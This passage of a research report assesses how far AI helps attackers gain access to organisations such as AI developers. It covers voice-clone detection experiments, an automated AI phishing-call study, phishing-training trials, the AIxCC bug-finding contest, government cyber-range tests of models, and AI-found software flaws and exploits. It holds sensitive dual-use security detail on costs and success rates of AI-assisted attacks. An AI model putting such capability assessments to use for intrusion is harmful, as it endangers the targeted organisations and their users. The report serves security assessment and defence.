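AI systems can also copy a person's voice from a short recording, which might allow an outsider to pose as a manager or IT staff by phone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played recordings to 604 listeners.

About half of the listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They accepted a clone as the real person about 80 percent of the time. The typical listener confused two different people with similar voices only 11 percent of the time, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. The other listeners heard single recordings and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of AI voices and 67.4 percent of real ones,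 compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Results vary widely in other experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of studies find accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. Knowing the speaker may not help, since participants in one experiment it reviews recognised the cloned voice of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted 73 percent of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their performance only slightly.

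The lowest figure for scam calls comes from a very small test, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), in which 22 participants each classified 16 recordings and were right 37.5 percent of the time. People who had attended security awareness programmes did about as badly, averaging 9.6 mistakes out of 16. The measured ability to distinguish AI voices from human ones was close to zero, so the score below 50 percent points to confusion rather than to AI voices sounding more human than human ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested directly for that second effect and did not find it for voices, although earlier researchers had reported it for faces.

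Faces are harder. Barrington and colleagues summarise studies in which people did no better than chance at telling whether a portrait photograph was real. Results for video with sound are mixed. Some experiments found accuracy only slightly above chance, while a large one using political speeches found accuracy of 80 percent or more. Famous politicians are a special case because most viewers know how they speak and what they are likely to say.

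These tests differ from a real call. Someone asked to label recordings as real or fake already suspects that some are fake, whereas an employee answering the phone probably does not. The matching task is closer to real life because the researchers did not tell those listeners that any voice might be artificial. However, the recordings averaged about five seconds, and people judged longer ones more accurately. A real caller also has to answer questions, but none of these experiments involved a live conversation with a supposed colleague or a video meeting like the one in the Hong Kong fraud. Even an employee who believes that the boss is calling may refuse to read out a password.

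### An automated caller

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether people would give secrets to an AI system that held the conversation itself. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) They recruited 240 paid volunteers, all of whom had agreed to studies involving deception, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer received a sheet of invented information, some of it confidential, and then took three calls. The volunteers did not know that the callers were automated or that one of the three was trying to get a secret.

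Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52 percent) disclosed the secret. The researchers varied how much warning people received, with 60 volunteers at each of four levels. Of the 60 told only to act professionally, 46 disclosed it, compared with 20 of the 60 told that the company had already suffered such attacks and that staff had to protect its information. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

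A third of the volunteers were asked for the chief executive's direct number, a third for the secretary's social security number and a third for the secretary's username and password. The published breakdown of failed calls implies that 35 of the 80 people in the password group disclosed the login. They included 6 of the 20 who had received the strongest warning, though 20 people are too few for a reliable rate. Disclosing a password is closer to a stolen login than clicking a link is.

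The role-play could have exaggerated the danger. Nobody loses anything by revealing an invented password, and volunteers may have thought that a good secretary should be helpful. Many people also dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually cooperative. The study could also have understated the danger. A real attacker could choose whom to call and try again with somebody else, and the 2024 technology used in the study sometimes interrupted people while they were spelling out a password.

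Instead of refusing outright, 48 of the 116 volunteers who kept the secret offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company's general address, and the system then gave up. These volunteers did not have to recognise an artificial voice. A company rule that staff never give out passwords by phone, and always call back on a known number, would also work however realistic the voices become.

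### What training changed

If AI makes convincing phishing messages easy to produce, a natural response is to train people to resist them. Ho and colleagues tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, they sent ten different test messages to 19,789 employees, each of whom received one message a month. Employees in four of the five groups saw one of four kinds of training when they clicked, and those in the fifth saw only an error page.

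Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten messages, about 14 percent of the untrained employees clicked, compared with about 12 percent of the trained ones. The hospital also required a separate security course every year, and employees who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had taken it long ago.

A likely reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24 percent. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message. They may already have been more conscientious, so the result does not show that requiring everyone to complete the exercise would work.

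*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more optimistic results from a company that trained its staff continuously for a year. The share of employees who fell for a test attack dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, and averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. But click rates depend heavily on the pretext, so easier test messages could produce the same decline as better judgement. The hospital trial is stronger evidence because it had an untrained comparison group.

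The hospital data can be compared with the formula for repeated attempts, 1−(1−p)^n, which assumes that attempts are independent. In the first month 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. At the average click rate of about 12.7 percent over all messages, the formula gives about 65 percent. The lower observed figure suggests that some people are consistently more careful than others. Even so, most of the staff eventually clicked, and an attacker who can keep sending messages does not need to know in advance who will.

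### Applying the results to AI developers

None of these experiments tested the staff of an AI developer. Those staff may know more about computers and expect to be targets, and their employers may have much better defences than a university. The published results give only weak evidence about whether technical knowledge protects people. Figueiredo and colleagues found no significant link between a volunteer's education or profession and whether the call succeeded, but with 240 people they could have missed a moderate one. More than a quarter of Heiding's volunteers worked in technology or computer science, but the researchers did not report that group's click rate separately.

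Rapid hiring may also make a company more vulnerable. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful test attacks. A fast-growing AI developer would have many newcomers who don't yet know what a normal request looks like.

The number of useful targets also affects how much AI adds. The German click rates were 5.9 percent for generic email, 10.4 percent for email personalised by AI and 24.2 percent for email personalised by an expert. The estimates below assume that 44 percent of those who click enter a password, as at the American university, that every password works, and that attempts are independent. These assumptions are generous to the attacker. If only ten employees have the access the attacker wants, the chance of getting at least one login is about 23 percent with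 generic email, 37 percent with AI and 68 percent with the expert. Writing to ten people would take the expert a little over an hour, so an attacker who has an expert would gain nothing from using an AI system of that quality.

If the attacker emails a thousand employees, all three methods are almost certain to produce a login under the same assumptions. The expert would need about three working weeks to write to them all, while the AI system would cost about $30. Generic email would cost even less and work nearly as reliably, so personalisation would matter mainly if the attacker had to stop early, for instance because somebody reported the first few messages. A phishing-resistant login would stop all three methods.

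## Contests and laboratory tests of automated bug finding

The other way to turn skill into access is to exploit flaws in software. An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit and then move from the first computer to others on the network. Researchers mostly test these steps separately, so a good result on one may be weak evidence about the others.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

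The largest contest in automated bug finding so far is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *SoK*, using the finalists' code and the organisers' database. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they are frank about what went wrong. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

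Each finalist built a system that had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The scored challenges used 24 real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted flaws in these projects. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that an AI model could not simply reproduce the answer from its training data. Some challenges covered a whole project and others only a recent change to one.

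A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail. A repair earned up to six, because it helps developers more. Systems could also score by judging whether other tools' bug reports were right and by grouping findings of the same flaw. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. This penalty dropped one team, Theori, from second place to third.

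None of this required an exploit. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the systems did attack one another, but the target programs were custom-made for the contest.

### What the finalists found

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 43 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

The published percentages differ. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides DARPA's programme manager presented at the time, gave 77 percent found and 61 percent repaired, out of 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86 and 68 percent. According to an editor's note, the contest administrator rechecked the total and counted 63 planted flaws. The review also lists 63, so the higher percentages are correct.

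The corrected page introduces a smaller mistake. It gives 68 percent as the share of identified flaws that the teams repaired, but the 43 repaired flaws are 68 percent of all 63. The teams repaired 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found.

For the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA (2024) reported that teams found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 in five projects. Carney gives the total planted as 59. The share of flaws found therefore rose from 37 percent in the semifinal to 86 percent in the final, while the share of found flaws that teams repaired rose only from 68 to 80 percent, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws. However, the rounds were not equally hard, because they used different projects and the semifinal confined the systems to a much more restrictive computing environment. The semifinal also accepted a repair only from a system that had itself proved the flaw existed.

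The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, compared with one in the semifinal. Maintainers of the affected project had found one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects. The higher count may include findings that the organisers had not finished checking and disclosing when DARPA made its announcement. Real flaws are better evidence than planted ones, and several finalists have kept looking for them in software that people use, as has Google's Big Sleep project.

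Carney's slides define the contest's best-known cost figure, about $152, as the cost per successful task rather than per flaw found. A task could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a set of linked findings. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found. This overestimates what one attacker would pay, because seven teams were looking for the same flaws and also paying for repairs.

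The winner's spending gives a better estimate of the cost per flaw. Team Atlanta used 87 percent of its $85,000 in cloud computing and 59 percent of its $50,000 in AI credits, or about $103,000. It scored 79.6 points for proving flaws, at no more than two points each, so it proved at least 40, at a cost of at most about $2,600 each, including the repair work. On RAND's scale, the $10,000 budget of an OC2 professional would cover a few such flaws. Specialists needed two years to build these systems, but the finalists have since released them as open source, so an attacker would not have to repeat that work.

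The market prices that RAND gave for zero-days are not a fair comparison, because buyers at those prices generally want a way into a particular product, while the contest paid for any flaw that made a program fail.

### What the language models added

Every finalist used fuzzing, an older technique in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures. Fuzzing is inexpensive and can run nonstop, but it uses little information about what input the program expects. A PDF reader, for example, will reject most random input before it reaches the faulty code.

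Language models helped in two main ways. Most teams had them write better starting inputs for the fuzzer. Most also had them read the code, pick out suspected flaws and try to write inputs that would trigger them. Several teams passed results between the model and the fuzzer. They gave the fuzzer the model's inputs that had nearly triggered a flaw, and they gave the model information about which parts of the program the fuzzer had not reached.

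To estimate how much language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on the contest's flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. More than half of the flaws could therefore be found without a language model, at least in laboratory conditions where the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the right part of each program. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs.

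The finalists found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of these. Their argument is indirect, because the logs were usually too incomplete for them to work out why a system had found a particular flaw. Only a few teams had improved their fuzzing in other ways, yet most teams did better than fuzzing alone. One team used only basic fuzzing and language models, and still found several flaws that fuzzing had missed.

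Of those 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges that directed the system to a recent change in the code. That is a big hint, since it narrows the search from millions of lines to far fewer. The hint is not unrealistic, because open-source projects publish their changes and attackers can see them too.

The results probably understate what the techniques could do even in 2025. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through the final. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The teams also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind today's best.

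The headline count overstates how dependable the repairs were. In a separate laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a proof of each flaw and asked for a repair. Its repairs for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that the repairs for 20 of those flaws were still wrong, and some merely hid the crash. This gives attackers a modest advantage, because a computer can confirm that an input crashes a program, but a person still has to check that a repair is right.

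### From a crash to an exploit

Crashing a program does not by itself give an attacker access. Some of the planted flaws could only make a program hang or run out of memory, which might take a service offline but would not let an intruder in. Others could in principle let an attacker control a machine, but contestants did not have to demonstrate this.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them short tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

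AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, so the tasks had become too easy to show the model's limit.

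In both cases, AISI either put a weakness in the system or chose the system because it had one. A test on real systems produced lower scores. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60 percent of the challenges.

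### Simulated company networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. AISI describes both as undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. It left a weak route through The Last Ones for models to find.

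Zero Energy is much harder. It represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer's network more closely than most test networks do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted no attack path this time, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can discover one on their own.

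| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
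| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the last three results on 1 December. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a network broken into in five hours for $50 refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

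Models have improved greatly since April, when the first to complete The Last Ones did so in fewer than a third of its attempts, on a weakly defended network with a route already in place. Eight months later, two models succeeded every time on a hardened network with no such route. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. It also reports that both models did original security research during the runs, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

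Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this network, because a true success rate below about 78 percent would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve runs faced the same defences and the same mistakes, and it cannot be used to estimate what proportion of companies would be breached.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A 15-hour run would give such a team time to notice the attack. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users,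 which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

The most important condition here was a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold would. It is hard to say how much this helped. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so if it had the same extra access, that access did not make the network easy.

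OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI considers its results consistent with that. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, but the run began inside the network, so "from start to finish" describes it only loosely.

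### When the test supplies the access

Each of these tests gives the AI system something that a real attacker might first have to obtain.

| Test | What the testers supply | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final | Source code and entry points for feeding in inputs | Making the program fail, or repairing it |
| AISI's short tasks | A self-contained system with a weakness | Exploiting the weakness |
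| The Last Ones | A position inside an undefended network | Taking over the network |
| Zero Energy | More internal access than intended, but no login | Compromising a hardened network |

How much this matters depends on how hard it is for an outsider to get what the test provides. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source project, so AIxCC gave competitors little that an outsider lacks, at least for that kind of software. A position inside a company's network is harder to get, and whether AI can turn skill into access depends on whether it helps an outsider get one. A test that starts the model inside the network cannot settle that question, however well the model does.

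Such a test can still show why footholds would become more valuable. An attack's chance of success is the chance of getting a foothold multiplied by the chance of getting from there to the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider has a 10 percent chance of getting a foothold, and that AI raises the chance of then reaching the target from 5 to 90 percent. The outsider's overall chance rises eighteenfold, from 0.5 to 9 percent, but they still fail more than nine times in ten, nearly always because they never got a foothold.

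For a disloyal employee, the first chance is already 100 percent, so the overall chance rises from 5 to 90 percent. The starting access in AISI's ranges is realistic in this case, because the employee already has it. The tests are therefore more direct evidence about insiders who lack technical skill, such as RAND's disgruntled researcher, than about the outsiders in most headlines about AI hacking. An employee would usually also have a working login, which the models on Zero Energy lacked.

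RAND's experts likewise scored OC1 amateurs and OC2 professionals well below OC3 attackers at expanding access they had already gained. Zero Energy tested much the same ability, and a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra would fit within an amateur's time and budget. The OC1 and OC2 scores now look too low for an attacker who can use such a model without its safeguards, at least against a network that nobody is monitoring. Assessing the scores for getting in from outside would require separate evidence.

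AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside it, to distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards. If the network still has no staff to deceive, the outside start will measure only how well models can break in through software. An attacker who could also send phishing messages might do better than the models in that test.

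## Flaws that AI has found in software people use

An outsider trying to break into an AI developer's systems has to work with the software the company runs, without a planted flaw or a starting position inside the network. AI systems have found thousands of flaws in widely used programs since late 2024, but only some of them could give an outsider access.

### From a flaw to access

An attacker can use a flaw to gain access only if the target runs an affected version of the software and has not yet installed a fix. The attacker must also be able to reach the faulty code, perhaps by sending data to a server or getting an employee to open a web page, and must have an exploit that works despite the machine's other defences.

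These conditions limit which companies an attacker could harm through a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that some companies use on servers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model found this 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. The exploit gave an attacker with no account on the server complete control of it, but only if the server ran a particular file-sharing service. Attackers cannot use it against a company that does not use FreeBSD or has installed the fix, and outsiders cannot use it directly against a company that keeps the service off the public internet.

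The first two conditions could become easier to meet if searching for flaws takes less effort. Attackers can then start with one company, learn which programs it exposes, and have an AI system examine those, instead of taking flaws where they find them and then looking for victims who match. The danger to a particular company therefore depends less on the total number of flaws AI has found than on how much effort it takes to find a usable flaw in a given program.

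### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches code for unknown flaws. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. In late 2024 it found its first flaw in real software, in SQLite, a small database built into many other programs. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* explained that Google called this a first only for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws.

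Attackers had already discovered the next important SQLite flaw (CVE-2025-6965). Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Google had found it before the attackers could use it. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that somebody was preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell what the flaw was. They passed what they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025), who was then running Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand.

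Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues had been, so outsiders cannot judge how much the clues narrowed the search or how imminent the attack was. The case is decent evidence that AI can speed up a defender who has some idea where to look, but much weaker evidence of what Big Sleep would have found without help.

In August 2025 Google published another 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* described them as ranging from low to high impact. Google's newer figures do not count Big Sleep's finds separately. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and a companion tool called CodeMender now check changes to the Chrome browser every day, and in May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users. Chrome's developers also fixed 1,072 security flaws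 in two successive releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. That total reflects Google's whole effort rather than AI's contribution alone, because it includes flaws found by people and by older techniques such as fuzzing.

### After the AIxCC final

The AIxCC finalists have since used their systems on software without planted flaws. DARPA set aside $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important programs. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA therefore paid an average of $10,000 per flaw, which does not measure what the searches cost.

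The teams had to adapt their systems first. The contest versions required tightly structured inputs and produced data for a scoring program, but maintainers need reports they can read. An attacker who downloads the contest software would have to do some of the same work, though not produce readable reports.

Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the team that came second, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies using Claude might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 and get back bugs of little value. Trail of Bits has its own system, so this is partly a competitor's view. But his point that a buyer doesn't know in advance what a search will find applies to attackers too.

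Other AI systems were also finding flaws in very carefully checked code by then. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company AISLE's report that its AI system found all twelve. Those discoveries came months before Anthropic announced the model that made AI bug finding famous.

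### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted these organisations to be able to repair important software before similar models became widely available.

The published costs are low. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost less than $500 on average. As with the AIxCC flaws, RAND's much higher prices for zero-days are not a fair comparison, because even the worst OpenBSD flaw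 could only crash a machine.

The results for Linux are more relevant to access. The model found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that gave full control of a machine to somebody who already had an ordinary account on it. The model was therefore more useful to a disloyal employee, or to an intruder who had already got into an account, than to an outsider.

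Browsers are more worrying because an outsider can reach them through a link. Carlini and colleagues report that the model exploited flaws in every major browser. In one case, they worked with it to build a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who opened it. Such a page would have taken over the computers of even those people in the American university's phishing experiment who clicked but entered no data. A phishing-resistant login would not have protected them, because the attacker would control a computer on which the employee was already logged in.

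Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model to find a way to run code on other people's machines, and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is a large gain in skill, but the engineers worked for the company that made the model and probably had colleagues and tools that an amateur would lack.

### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about six weeks. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws and 62.4 percent as high or critical.

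Maintainers have rated flaws as less severe than Claude has. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own published records. Maintainers may know better than an outside reviewer whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. If so, the disagreement is partly about the second condition for access, not about whether the flaw exists.

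Anthropic's records give differing counts of repaired flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 in Anthropic's detailed ledger in November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) had listed 629 a week earlier. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September and pointed out that Anthropic updated the ledger only occasionally, so it may be out of date. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

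VulnCheck also tracked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and it knew of only two that attackers had used. This suggests that few of the flaws AI finds lead to break-ins, at least in the first months. The other 440 are not necessarily harmless. Attackers may have used some without anyone noticing, and Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws privately so that they can repair them first.

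### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research organisation, answered separately for exploiting flaws and for finding them.

Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put the model about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. One of Anthropic's own tests shows the same jump. Carlini and colleagues gave models flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

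Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a leap in finding flaws. It counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, which were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Some of this rise may be due to spending, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them, and AISLE's results with OpenSSL make this more plausible.

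The test on curl, a heavily checked download tool, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which reported five flaws. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to a "more advanced degree than the other tools". But curl is an extreme case, so we can infer little from it about ordinary software that nobody has scanned.

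Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at picking out the flaws that matter. Both save human time. An attacker with one or two people would probably benefit more from that than a state with a thousand, though Epoch AI does not make this comparison.

Companies always have some known flaws they have not yet repaired, so an attacker who can exploit those does not need to find a new one to gain access. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

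### An expert working with an ordinary model

*I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), published by the security company Hacktron, shows what an expert could do with a commercially available model. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's technical chief, describes using Claude Opus to attack the copy of Chrome built into the chat program Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date. After a week the exploit worked, and he proved it by making the computer open its calculator, which was harmless but showed that an attacker could run other programs too.

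The model cost $2,283 to run, and Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports 1,765 requests and stresses that the model did not act alone. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* gives a fuller cost of $6,283. The extra $4,000 would equal about $200 an hour for Pedhapati's time.

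Either figure fits within the $10,000 and several weeks that RAND allows an OC2 professional, but exceeds the $1,000 it allows an OC1 amateur. An amateur also might not have been able to get the model unstuck. The cost is far below the $500,000 that RAND mentioned for a Chrome flaw, but that price is presumably for a flaw in the current version of the browser. Pedhapati's experiment shows that an expert can attack neglected software cheaply. It also shows why updating Chrome may not be enough, since other programs can contain older copies of it.

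A researcher at Hacktron used Claude to find a suitable known browser flaw and got into the live systems of PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites and apps. The work took about 36 hours. PostHog's servers ran a browser as part of its product, so the researcher did not have to trick an employee into opening anything. This is much better evidence that technical skill can produce access than a crash in a laboratory, although the skill came from an expert as well as from the model.

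### Repairs and the people who make them

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them and users install the fixes. Large companies can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

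The work has piled up for the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software that those companies use. The May figures below are from Anthropic's dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

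The repaired share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unrepaired rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. It probably misses some repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that average can only include flaws already repaired.

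Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people, and checking a report takes time even if it is wrong. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not consider the bugs vulnerabilities.

Flaws that Anthropic has found but nobody has fixed give attackers another reason to break into an AI developer. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in November, most of which had not reached a maintainer. Many will turn out to be duplicates, mistakes or minor bugs, but a thief who copied the list would still get many possible ways into other organisations. Other people can also find the same flaws independently. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

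Once a repair exists, users still have to install it. One official says this takes an average of 491 days in healthcare. Google says it can assess a flaw in Chrome, fix it, and test and release the repair in one or two days, but it then has to wait for people to restart their browsers. Chrome's code is public, so an attacker can study a repair and work out what was wrong before most users have installed the new version.

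AI makes this delay more dangerous, especially for organisations that used to install repairs before attackers could exploit the flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that experts said would have taken them weeks. Suppose an attacker used to need three weeks to turn a published repair into an exploit, and now needs one day. An organisation that takes 491 days to install the repair is exposed for 490 days instead of 470, which is a small change. A company that installs repairs within two weeks used to be protected from this attacker, but is now exposed for up to 13 days. The leading AI developers should be among the careful companies that lose this protection.

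Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they release new code. The curl result gives this some support, since the model found little in code that other tools had already searched. But a stronger model may find flaws that today's models miss, and attackers can use the same models as defenders to find flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet.

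### Weaknesses in cryptography

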